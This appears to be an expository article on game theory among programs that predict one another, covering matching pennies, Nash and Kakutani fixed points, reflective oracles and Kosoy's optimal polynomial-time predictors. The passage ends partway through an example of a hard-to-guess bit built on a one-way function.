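# Equilibrium among agents with limited computation that predict one another

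## Why mutual prediction leads to a circle

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several people, firms or machines choose. To choose well, each player has to forecast what the others will do, but the others are forecasting too, so each forecast depends on the rest. A state in which all the forecasts are consistent is usually described as a Nash equilibrium. This description doesn't specify how players arrive at their forecasts, which is a problem when the players are computer programs, because a program has to finish computing its forecast before it can act.

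### Matching pennies

A game in normal form, also called strategic form, consists of a finite set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a utility function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. All players choose once, without seeing what the others choose. This definition, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), is enough here.

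Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which forecasting causes trouble. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins a dollar; if they differ, the second player wins it. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, with the first player's payoff written first:

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

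A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff possible against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one the loser would have won by showing the other side. So game theorists also allow mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions, and rank them by expected payoff.

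Suppose the second player shows heads with probability $q$. Heads then earns the first player $q$ on average, and tails earns $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.6, the first player does best to show heads every time. But then the second player should always show tails, which makes $q$ zero rather than 0.6. The same reasoning rules out every $q$ above one half, and a symmetric argument rules out every $q$ below it. That leaves $q = 1/2$, where the first player earns 0.5 whatever it does. Now let $p$ be the first player's probability of heads. Heads earns the second player $1-p$ on average, and tails earns $p$. Nash (1951) shows that players in equilibrium put probability only on actions that are optimal for them. Since the second player mixes heads and tails, both must earn it the same amount, so $p = 1/2$. The only equilibrium is therefore for each player to show heads with probability one half.

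At the equilibrium, neither player has a reason of its own to play each action with probability one half rather than use some other mixture. These probabilities serve to keep the opponent indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the meaning of such probabilities is controversial. The players may leave the choice to a randomizing device, or the probabilities may describe the opponents' uncertainty about a choice that is itself definite. The second interpretation is plausible for programs, because a program can be deterministic even if its opponent doesn't have time to work out its output.

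An approximate or ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes the definition to let each player gain up to ε by changing strategy. If both players show heads with probability 0.55, the first wins with probability 0.505 and could raise that to 0.55 by always showing heads. The second wins with probability 0.495 and could raise that to 0.55 by always showing tails. The larger gain is 0.055, so the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.055. The definition is useful only when ε is small relative to the stakes. In a game for one dollar, every pair of strategies qualifies when ε = 1.

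### What the fixed-point theorems guarantee

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. In Nash's terms, one combination of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. It is therefore a fixed point of the mapping that sends each combination to the set of combinations that counter it, meaning a point that lies in its own image.

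Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is the simpler of the two background results. Any continuous function from a compact, convex set in ordinary Euclidean space into itself maps at least one point to itself. A compact set is bounded and includes its edges, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. In one dimension, the function's graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input.

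Best responses do not form a continuous function. In matching pennies, the first player's best response jumps from "always tails" to "always heads" as $q$ passes one half, and at exactly one half every mixture is a best response. Kakutani's theorem covers this case. As Glicksberg (1952) states it, the mapping may send each point of a compact convex set to a subset of that set. If each of these subsets is nonempty and convex, and the graph of the mapping is closed, then some point lies in its own image. For best responses, a closed graph means that if a sequence of strategies converges, and a sequence of best responses to them also converges, then the second limit is a best response to the first.

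Randomizing makes both the set of possible plays and the sets of best responses convex. Without it, the possible plays of matching pennies are four isolated points, and the best-response mapping cycles through them. If both players show heads, the best responses are heads for the first and tails for the second. Responding repeatedly then gives tails and tails, tails and heads, and heads and heads again. With mixed strategies, the possible plays fill a square that has these four points as its corners, with $p$ along one side and $q$ along the other, and the fixed point is at the centre. The sets of best responses are convex because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so any mixture of two strategies that both earn the maximum also earns it. If players instead settled every tie by showing heads, their best responses would always be a corner of the square, and there would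 be no fixed point.

Neither theorem gives a fast way to find a fixed point, and there may be several. Glicksberg extended Kakutani's result from Euclidean space to a broad class of infinite-dimensional spaces. This extension is useful for programs because a forecaster that may behave differently at every problem size has infinitely many coordinates.

### Two programs that know each other's code

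Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, set up matching pennies between two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and time. Both machines are deterministic, and each knows the full state of the world when it starts deliberating, including the other's source code. (It is possible for two programs to have access to each other's text; this follows from a classical result, Kleene's second recursion theorem.)

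If both players choose their moves in the obvious way, by running the opponent's program and responding to its output, the first program starts running the second, which starts running the first, and so on without end. No copy ever reaches the line where it picks a side of the coin, so neither player ever moves.

A time limit does not solve this problem. If each program has a million steps and the opponent uses all of them, a simulator has to reproduce all million to see the final answer, then needs a few more to act on it. It therefore has to stop the simulation early and guess. A program with a much larger budget could simulate one with a smaller budget, but the program with the smaller budget would still have to guess.

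Fallenstein and colleagues have a second argument that rules out every method of prediction, including analyzing the opponent's code without simulating it. Suppose both programs predict each other correctly and play best responses. Since the first program is deterministic, it shows either heads or tails. If it shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. The first predicts that in turn and shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. So two deterministic programs cannot both play best responses to correct predictions of each other in this game, however much computing power they have.

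In a simple coordination game, by contrast, both players get 1 if they both go left or both go right, and nothing otherwise. They can correctly predict that both will go left or that both will go right, but the payoffs don't determine which of these to predict. Circular prediction can therefore be a problem either because no set of definite predictions is consistent or because more than one is.

In a passage of *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, the economist Ken Binmore imagined a game that opens with the machines exchanging their Gödel numbers, numbers that encode their complete designs. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict the others, and a universal Turing machine, which can run any machine from its description, can do so. But Binmore denied that a machine can predict its opponents without error while it is itself a player.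 He argued that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

A spectator can predict a machine by simulating it, provided the machine eventually stops. A participant can also predict an opponent whose program ignores it, such as one that always shows heads, but prediction fails when the opponent is predicting the participant in turn. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If the game and the opponents' strategies are computable, one Turing machine can simulate them all from a player's point of view, but the opponents' strategies presumably depend on their own reasoning about that player.

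Giving both players a halting oracle does not remove the circle. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program ever stops. A player with one can predict any ordinary program by asking whether it stops and running it if it does. But the opponent has the oracle too, so it is not an ordinary program, and Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another such machine. A stronger oracle could handle those machines, but both players would then have the stronger oracle, and again neither could in general predict the other. No oracle can give definite, correct answers about every program that consults it, because one such program asks the oracle what it will output and then outputs the opposite. The reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues propose, avoids this contradiction by answering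 some questions at random.

In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame found a related failure in games that the same players play repeatedly. Earlier work had mostly restricted the players to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite memory. Every strategy that an automaton can carry out has a best response that an automaton can also carry out, but there may be no automaton that can find that response. A Turing machine can always find it. Nachbar and Zame showed that the gap between carrying out a best response and finding one remains when the players themselves are Turing machines.

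Classical game theory avoids this circle by treating players as special objects, which the description of a game lists along with their mixed strategies. Fallenstein and colleagues object that real players are physical things, no more special than rocks or clouds, and that a player should be able to reason about an opponent as an ordinary part of its surroundings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) pursues the same goal by looking for a class of possible worlds that includes worlds containing the agents that reason about the class.

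### The causal counterfactual

A player needs to know how much each of its own actions would earn, so the thing to forecast is a utility for each action. This requires a rule for what would have happened had the player acted otherwise. The rule here is the causal counterfactual: keep the other players' behaviour as it is, replace this player's action, and compute the utility of what follows. Fallenstein and colleagues picture a robot whose output signal someone overwrites with a 0 or a 1 while the rest of the world runs on unchanged. If $F$ is the program that turns the actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ of all the players into an outcome, the counterfactual outcome for player $i$ and action $a$ is

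$$W_i(a) = F(A_1, \dots, A_{i-1}, a, A_{i+1}, \dots, A_n).$$

In matching pennies, the first player's expected counterfactual utility for heads equals the probability that the second player shows heads. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected counterfactual utility follows causal decision theory (CDT).

Vanessa Kosoy, whose forum posts from 2015 and 2016 contain the main results for players with limited computation, uses the same counterfactual. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* defines it as a function that evaluates the other players and then computes the utility of the selected action. Her agents use a bounded program, an "optimal predictor", to forecast the function's value without running it, and they choose based on the forecast.

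The causal rule assumes that the other players' outputs stay fixed when one player's output changes. Some decision theories reject the rule because, if the opponent is an exact, deterministic copy of the player, the player's output cannot change without the copy's changing too. Under the rule, the dependence between players is circular. The first player's counterfactual utilities depend on what the second player does, which depends on the second player's forecast of its own counterfactual utilities, and those utilities depend on what the first player does.

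### What a bounded program may use

Computer scientists measure a program's efficiency by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, usually the length $k$ of the input in bits. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of $k$. It runs in quasi-polynomial time if the bound has the form $2^{(\log k)^c}$ for a constant $c$. When $c > 1$, this bound outgrows every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential. For an input of 1,024 bits, $k^2$ is about a million and $2^{(\log k)^2}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^k$ is about $10^{308}$. These bounds describe what happens as $k$ grows, so a guarantee based on them may imply little about any particular size.

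A bounded program may also flip coins. Formally, it receives its input along with a string of random bits no longer than it has time to read. Its output is then a random variable, so the program can play a mixed strategy.

The last resource is advice, a short string that the program receives for each problem size $k$, the same for every input of that size. In *Reflection with optimal predictors*, Kosoy explains it as precomputation, which may require a lot of computing power or even be impossible for any computer. This work does not count toward the program's running time. The string's length is limited to roughly a constant times the logarithm of $k$. If $k$ is 1,024 bits and the constant is 3, the advice is 30 bits long, so there are $k^3$, or about a billion, possible strings. A polynomial-time program could therefore go through all of them, but it generally cannot tell which one is good.

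Advice can also be random, meaning that the program receives a string drawn from a probability distribution. Probability distributions over strings form a convex set, as mixed strategies do, so the fixed-point theorems can be used even with programs.

We fix a class of programs by limiting their time, coin flips and advice. Each player has a forecaster from this class and a rule for turning forecasts into actions. We write $P$ for the collection of all the players' forecasters. $P$ determines how everyone plays, and therefore the function each forecaster has to predict. For which $P$ is every forecaster, with all the others in place, about as accurate as any program in the class could be? When the players act on such a $P$, is the result a Nash equilibrium, and if so, against which rival strategies and up to what error?

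## Reflective oracles: exact prediction without resource limits

Fallenstein and colleagues let players with no limits on computing power predict one another by giving them all the same oracle, called a reflective oracle. It compares the probability that a program will take an action with a given number, rather than predicting which action the program will take. When the probability exactly equals the number, the oracle may answer at random.

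### The reflection conditions

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and call an oracle $O$. Each call passes the oracle a pair $(M, p)$, where $M$ describes a probabilistic oracle machine and $p$ is a rational number from 0 to 1. The oracle returns 0 or 1 to indicate, roughly, whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $M$ may call the oracle too, so $M^O()$ denotes $M$ run with oracle $O$. The pair counts as a query if $M^O()$ halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1.

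Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions on every query:

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O()=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(O(M,p)=1)=1$$

$$\mathbb{P}(M^O()=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}(O(M,p)=0)=1$$

If $M$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 1 with any probability. Every call uses fresh randomness, so two calls with the same query can return different answers. A table of the probability of answer 1 for each query therefore describes the oracle completely. An oracle is reflective on a set $R$ of queries if it meets the conditions for every query in $R$.

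A program can use such an oracle to find another program's output probability to any precision by binary search, as Wyeth and colleagues do. If $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, a call with $p = 1/2$ returns 0, a call with $1/4$ returns 1, and a call with $3/8$ returns 0. Ten calls narrow the range to less than a thousandth. If a call uses the exact probability, the answer is random, but either answer leaves the right value at the edge of the remaining range. The search never runs $M$, so two programs can search for each other's probabilities without starting an endless regress.

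Some machines may run forever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) restates the definition and covers these machines with a single number $q$ for each machine and input. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. Then $q$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle returns 1 for every threshold below $q$ and 0 for every threshold above it, and may randomize only at $q$. In effect, the oracle assigns outputs to runs that never produce one, and different reflective oracles may assign them differently.

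### The liar machine

The program that defeats every deterministic oracle asks for its own output and returns the opposite. Its counterpart here is

$$M^O() = 1 - O(M, 0.5).$$

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1 on the pair $(M, 0.5)$. The machine then outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were below one half, $1-x$ would be above it, and the first condition would require $x = 1$. If $x$ were above one half, the second condition would require $x = 0$. That leaves $x = 1/2$, where the machine also outputs 1 half the time and neither condition applies. Wyeth and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query by flipping a fair coin.

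The coin can be biased. If the machine uses the threshold 0.25 instead, the same argument gives $1 - x = 0.25$, so the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.75.

Other programs can predict the original liar as accurately as possible by using the oracle to estimate its output probability. A call with threshold 0.49 returns 1 and a call with threshold 0.51 returns 0, so the probability is between 0.49 and 0.51, and further calls can narrow this range as far as desired. No call reveals the outcome of a particular run. The earlier argument against correct mutual prediction in matching pennies was about predicting actions, so it doesn't rule out correct predictions of probabilities.

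The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* considers the opposite machine, $M^O() = O(M, 0.5)$, which outputs the oracle's answer about the machine itself. If $x$ is the probability that the machine outputs 1, the reflection conditions require $x = 1$ whenever $x > 1/2$ and $x = 0$ whenever $x < 1/2$, and they also allow $x = 1/2$. So $x$ can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and nothing in the machine favours one of these values.

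### One call per decision

An agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the program $W(a)$ computes the causal counterfactual for action $a$. If the agent is unsure what world it is in, the program draws a hypothesis from the agent's probability distribution and simulates it. The utility function $u$ takes rational values between 0 and 1.

Running $W(0)$ and $W(1)$ many times to estimate the expected utilities could restart the endless mutual simulation. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine that nobody needs to run in order to make the decision:

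$$E^O() = \text{flip}\left(\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}\right),$$

where flip$(r)$ returns 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving turns it into a probability. Averaged over everything random in the world, $E$ outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below one half exactly when action 0 does.

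The agent's whole program is $A^O() = O(E, 1/2)$. It passes the description of $E$ to the oracle and takes the action the oracle returns. By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, the agent always maximizes expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the pair $(E, 1/2)$. The oracle may randomize only when the actions are equally good, and then any choice maximizes expected utility.

In the paper's example, action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15. Dividing each payment by \$20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75, so $E$ outputs 1 with probability $(0.75 - 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375$. A reflective oracle therefore returns 0, and the agent takes the \$20. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better of these with the third, and so on.

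An agent of this kind makes a fixed number of calls to the oracle and then stops, so other programs can safely include it in their simulations. This is why the construction still works when the world contains several such agents.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

Let action 1 be heads, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the two players show heads. (The letter $p$ now stands for the oracle's threshold.) Heads earns the first player $s_2$ on average and tails earns $1 - s_2$, so its machine $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability

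$$\frac{s_2 - (1-s_2) + 1}{2} = s_2.$$

The same calculation for the second player gives $1 - s_1$ for $E_2$. The first player's call thus compares $s_2$ with one half, and the second player's compares $1 - s_1$ with one half. Each player's move is the answer to its call, so the oracle returns 1 with probability $s_1$ on the first player's call and $s_2$ on the second player's.

If $s_2$ were above one half, the oracle would have to return 1 to the first player, making $s_1 = 1$. Then $1 - s_1$ would be zero, so the oracle would have to return 0 to the second player, making $s_2 = 0$, which is a contradiction. Assuming that $s_2$ is below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way, so $s_2 = 1/2$. This means the oracle gives the second player a random answer, which it can do only if $1 - s_1 = 1/2$, so $s_1 = 1/2$ too.

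The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from either player's program, and the reflection conditions fix its probability. So neither player has to choose the mixture that keeps its opponent indifferent, which it would have no reason of its own to do. If the mixture were different, the oracle would no longer be reflective.

### Why the players always reach an equilibrium

The result for matching pennies extends to games with any number of players, each with two actions. The definitions of $F$, $W_i$ and $E_i$ are the same as before, with $W_i(a)$ running the other players' programs to find their actions. Each player's program is $A_i^O() = O(E_i, 1/2)$, and $s_i$ is the probability that it outputs 1. By Theorem 4.1, $(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the $n$ queries $(E_1, 1/2), \dots, (E_n, 1/2)$.

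Since the oracle answers each call independently, the other players' actions inside $W_i$ have the same joint distribution as independent mixed strategies. Player $i$ is therefore playing a best response if and only if every action $a$ it plays with positive probability maximizes the expected utility of $W_i(a)$. By Theorem 3.1, this holds if and only if the oracle is reflective on $(E_i, 1/2)$. The theorem follows by applying this equivalence to every player.

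Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. For such a game, $F$ can return the list of actions without calling the oracle. Take an equilibrium $(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ and any oracle that returns 1 on $(E_i, 1/2)$ with probability $s_i$. This oracle is reflective on the players' queries, though it may not be reflective on others. By a version of the existence theorem below, for any oracle and any set of queries, there is another oracle that is reflective on that set and agrees with the first outside it. If we apply this to all queries except the players' own, the new oracle is reflective everywhere and still produces the chosen equilibrium.

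### From an equilibrium back to an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues also turn questions about oracles into games. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a finite set $R$ of $n$ queries $(M_1, p_1), \dots, (M_n, p_n)$ whose machines call the oracle only on pairs in $R$ and make at most $B$ calls each. From these queries they construct an ordinary game with $n(2B+1)$ players, each with two actions. In any Nash equilibrium of this game, the mixed strategies of $n$ of the players give an oracle that is reflective on $R$.

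These $n$ are the main players, one for each query. The probability $s_i$ that main player $i$ chooses action 1 becomes the probability that the oracle returns 1 on $(M_i, p_i)$. Action 0 gives this player a payoff of $p_i$, and action 1 should give a payoff equal to the probability that $M_i$ outputs 1. The player will then choose 1 when that probability is above $p_i$ and 0 when it is below, as the reflection conditions require.

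The payoff for action 1 is difficult to write because a machine can make the same call more than once. For example, a machine might make a call twice and output 1 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $x$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $x^2$. Expected payoffs in a game contain no such squares, because each player acts only once. If the payoff used the main player's single action for both calls, the two answers would always agree, and the probability would be $x$. Each main player therefore gets $B$ copy players, who choose action 1 with the same probability but act independently, to provide a separate draw for every call.

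Even the liar machine, which makes only one call, needs a copy. Its main player should earn 0.5 for action 0 and $1-s$ for action 1, where $s$ is the player's own probability of choosing action 1. A payoff table can depend on a player's action but not on the probability of that action. With a copy, the table can set the payoff for action 1 to 1 if the copy plays 0 and to 0 if the copy plays 1.

To keep a copy's probability equal to the main player's, the construction adds one auxiliary player per copy. The copy earns 1 if it matches the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 if it matches the main player but the copy doesn't. Let $s$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the main player and the copy play 1. The auxiliary player earns $(1-s)c$ on average by playing 0 and $s(1-c)$ by playing 1, a difference of $c - s$. If $c > s$, the auxiliary player would always play 0, so the copy would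 too, giving $c = 0$. If $c < s$, both would always play 1, giving $c = 1$. Both cases are contradictory, so $c = s$ in equilibrium.

The constructed game has $n$ main players, $nB$ copies and $nB$ auxiliary players. The liar becomes a three-player game. Matching pennies, in which each $E_i$ may run the opponent's program once per action, has $n = 2$ and $B = 2$, so the construction turns a two-player game into a ten-player game. This isn't an efficient way to find an equilibrium, but it uses only Nash's theorem to prove that such oracles exist, and any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can fill in this finite part of the oracle's table.

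### Why a complete reflective oracle exists

The game construction doesn't cover all queries at once, because there are infinitely many and no common bound on the number of calls. For the general case, Fallenstein and colleagues return to fixed points and look for two functions together. query$(M,p)$ is the probability that the oracle returns 1 on the pair $(M,p)$, and eval$(M)$ is meant to be the probability that $M$ outputs 1 when it uses this oracle. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so a pair of functions is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube. The cube is convex, and compact if convergence means that each coordinate converges separately.

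The next step defines a mapping that sends each point (query, eval) to a set of revised points (query′, eval′). The rule for query′ restates the reflection conditions. The value of query′$(M,p)$ is 1 if eval$(M) > p$, 0 if eval$(M) < p$, and anything from 0 to 1 if eval$(M) = p$.

The rule for eval′ looks only one step ahead. It treats the state of a machine after one step of computation as a new machine, which already has an eval value:

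- If $M$ takes a deterministic step to $N$, then eval′$(M)$ = eval$(N)$.
- If $M$ flips a coin that leads to $N$ with probability $r$ and to $N'$ otherwise, then eval′$(M)$ = $r\,$eval$(N) + (1-r)\,$eval$(N')$.
- If $M$ calls the oracle on $(M', p)$, the same formula applies with $r$ = query$(M',p)$, where $N$ is the state after the answer 1 and $N'$ the state after the answer 0.
- If $M$ has halted with output 0 or 1, eval′$(M)$ is that output. If it has halted with anything else, any value is allowed.

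At a fixed point, where the pair of functions belongs to its own set of revisions, induction on $T$ shows that eval$(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within $T$ steps. If $M$ halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, the two bounds converge to the same value as $T$ grows, so eval$(M)$ is the probability that $M$ outputs 1. The rule for query then makes the oracle reflective. If $M$ may run forever, the bounds leave a gap, and eval$(M)$ is the number $q$ in Kusum's definition. If $M$ only loops, any value of eval$(M)$ satisfies the equations.

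To show that a fixed point exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The sets of revisions are clearly nonempty and convex, so it is enough to check that the graph is closed, meaning that when a sequence of points and their revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is a revision of the limit of the points. The rules for eval′ are equations between continuous expressions, so they still hold in the limit. For query′, if the limit of eval$(M)$ is above $p$, then eval$(M)$ itself is above $p$ from some point in the sequence onward. From that point on, query′$(M,p)$ is 1, so its limit is also 1. The case below $p$ is symmetric, and when the limit is exactly $p$ there is nothing to check.

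The last case would fail if the oracle had to break ties in a fixed way, for example by always returning 0 when the probabilities were equal. Along a sequence in which eval$(M)$ falls towards $p$ from above, query′$(M,p)$ would be 1 at every step and so would converge to 1, but the rule would require 0 at the limit. The graph would therefore not be closed, and the liar machine shows that there would be no fixed point either.

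The proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle, although Wyeth and colleagues show that an ordinary program can approximate some of them in the limit. The proof also gives no reason to expect that only one exists.

### Are the players still special?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. This is clearly right in one respect, because an agent's program needs only $W_i$, not a list of players. If a thermostat replaced the opponent, the method of choosing would stay the same. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Taylor worked, also describes a companion paper that applies the idea to AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't accurately model an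 opponent that is another AIXI, but a variant with a reflective oracle can. The agent's own action still has a special place, because someone has to specify where it enters the world before $W_i$ is defined.

A harder problem is that all the agents must consult the same oracle. In the left-right game, both players earn 1 if they go the same way and nothing otherwise. If action 1 is left, $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability $s_2$, and $E_2$ outputs 1 with probability $s_1$. This is a two-player version of the truth-telling machine, and it also has three solutions: both go left, both go right, or each goes left with probability one half. The players' programs and payoffs are the same in all three, so which solution they play depends entirely on the oracle's table.

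Suppose the players have different reflective oracles. The first player's oracle has the solution in which both go left, and the second player's has the one in which both go right. The first player goes left, the second goes right, and they earn nothing. This can happen even though both oracles satisfy the reflection conditions, because each oracle correctly describes what the other player's program would do with that same oracle, but the other player is using a different one. In matching pennies, having different reflective oracles does no harm, because every reflective oracle gives one half on both queries. Sharing an oracle therefore matters most in games with several equilibria, where it determines which one the players reach.

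Wyeth and colleagues, who build on reflective oracles, describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know, and they write that the assumption of a common oracle is hard to justify. They also note that if each player had its own oracle, the oracles would have to answer queries about one another consistently. Oracles that did so would amount to a single shared table, so giving each player its own would only restate the assumption. Wyeth and colleagues also observe that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, since the oracle has freedom in which outputs it assigns to machines that never halt. Players who share an oracle could therefore share an unlimited amount of information beyond the equilibrium itself.

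Classical game theory doesn't explain how players settle on one equilibrium either, and Theorem 4.1 and its converse leave the set of equilibria unchanged. But the claim that players no longer get special treatment is only partly right, because the mixed strategies that classical theory lists are now entries in the oracle's table. The paper shows that exact mutual prediction is consistent, but not how separate agents would come to make the same predictions. A shared history of play doesn't explain this in the later work on learning, because those players share the oracle from the start. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption more natural for a single agent that predicts itself, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

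One could try to reduce the oracle's freedom by adding conditions. Participants in a May 2015 workshop borrowed one from game theory, according to the *MIRIx Stanford report*. They add a little noise to every oracle call and accept only those reflective oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs. Suppose that both players earn 1 if they both go left and nothing otherwise. Both going right is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. But $E_1$ then outputs 1 with probability $(1 + s_2)/2$, which is exactly one half only when $s_2 = 0$. With any noise, $s_2$ is positive, so the oracle has to send the first player left. The condition removes this bad equilibrium, but it still allows all three solutions of the original left-right game.

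The oracle could also coordinate its answers. The workshop considered drawing a complete table of fixed answers at random, so that different players' answers can be correlated, while judging each action by its causal counterfactual. But this permits too many outcomes. Suppose that half the time the first player goes left and the second right, and half the time the reverse. Each player's opponent goes left half the time overall, so both actions look equally good, and the rule allows this outcome even though the players always miss each other.

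The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* fixes this by requiring each answer to be correct given that the oracle has returned it. A player who receives "left" must then account for the other having received "right". The oracles that meet this requirement correspond to correlated equilibria, in which a common random signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by deviating from the recommended action. Unlike ordinary reflective oracles, they form a convex set, and they allow the players to go left together half the time and right together the other half. However, the construction forbids any query whose correct answer depends on the oracle's answer to that same query, which excludes the liar machine.

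## Optimal predictors: the best forecast a bounded program can make

A reflective oracle answers every query at no cost, however hard the query is. A program with limited time has to forecast, and its forecast can be uncertain even when it has all the relevant information. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, illustrate this with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. The plate settles the question, but neither person can factor the number in their head. About 6 percent of numbers around that size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little over 20 percent, so the bet is worth taking. (It loses, because 7614829 is 271 times 28099.)

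MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduces Kosoy and Appel's work as a framework for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. When an optimal predictor assigns a probability such as 20 percent, that number has a precise meaning. It is the forecast that no program with the same resources can noticeably improve on. Kosoy and Appel call such programs optimal polynomial-time estimators, and "optimal predictors" is the name used in Kosoy's forum posts.

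### The estimation problem

A distributional estimation problem is a pair $(\mu, f)$. For each problem size $k$, $\mu^k is a probability distribution over finite bit strings, which serve as inputs. The function $f$ assigns a number within fixed bounds to every input that can occur. If $f$ takes only the values 0 and 1, each input is a yes-or-no question and a forecast is a probability. In a game, the input describes the situation and an action, and $f$ gives the action's expected counterfactual utility.

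The distribution is part of the problem because only a forecast's average error matters. The best guess about a number plate depends on which plates are common, and a mistake on a plate that never occurs doesn't affect that average.

Kosoy and Appel measure accuracy by squared error. Suppose that, as far as the forecaster can tell, the answer is yes with probability $p$. A forecast of $q$ then has an expected squared error of

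$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. The same holds for quantities other than probabilities: the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the expected value. In ordinary probability theory, a forecaster who sees only part of the input does best to give the expected value of $f$ given that part. Kosoy and Appel keep the squared error but replace the limit on what the forecaster sees with a limit on what it can compute.

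### Predictors and rivals

A predictor $P$ is a program that receives the problem size $k$, a time index $j$, the input $x$, some coin flips and an advice string. Its running time is at most polynomial in $k$ and $j$, so a larger $j$ allows more time for inputs of the same size. The advice may depend on $k$ and $j$ but not on $x$, and its length is at most a constant times $(\log(k+1) + \log(j+1))$. All logarithms here have base 2. An earlier post, *Optimal predictor schemes*, used Boolean circuits of polynomial size instead of programs, which amounts to allowing much longer advice.

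Write $P^{kj}$ for the predictor's output. $P$ is optimal if for every rival $Q$ of the same kind there is a function $\delta$ in a chosen error class such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P^{kj}-f)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^{kj}-f)^2\big] + \delta(k,j).$$

The expectation is over the input and the coin flips. Without $\delta$, the definition would be too strict, because a rival can always store the answers for finitely many sizes. The function $\delta$ may depend on the rival, but Kosoy and Appel show that for any one rival program, a single $\delta$ works for all the advice strings it might receive.

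The error class determines which shortfalls are small enough to ignore. Kosoy's posts call it a proto-error space, and Kosoy and Appel call it a fall space. It is a set of bounded, nonnegative functions that meets three conditions:

- The sum of two functions in the class is in the class, so an argument can combine several small errors.
- Any function that is nowhere larger than a member is also in the class.
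- The class contains $2^{-h}$ for some polynomial $h$, so rounding errors do no harm if the program computes enough digits.

For problems without a time index, a common choice is the class of negligible functions, which shrink faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. Many proofs turn a bound of $\delta$ into one of $\sqrt{\delta}$, which is larger when $\delta$ is small. *Reflection with optimal predictors* therefore also defines a looser optimality condition, in which $\delta$ may be a fixed positive power of a function in the class.

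### A bit that no bounded program can guess

Some functions, called one-way, are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, hard to invert. Let $g$ be a one-way function that never sends two different strings to the same output, and let $x$ and $y$ be two random $k$-bit strings. The forecaster receives $g(x)$ and $y$ and has to forecast a single bit, which is 1 if the number of positions where $x$ and $y$ both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For $x = 1011$ and $y = 0110$, there is one such position, so the bit is 1.

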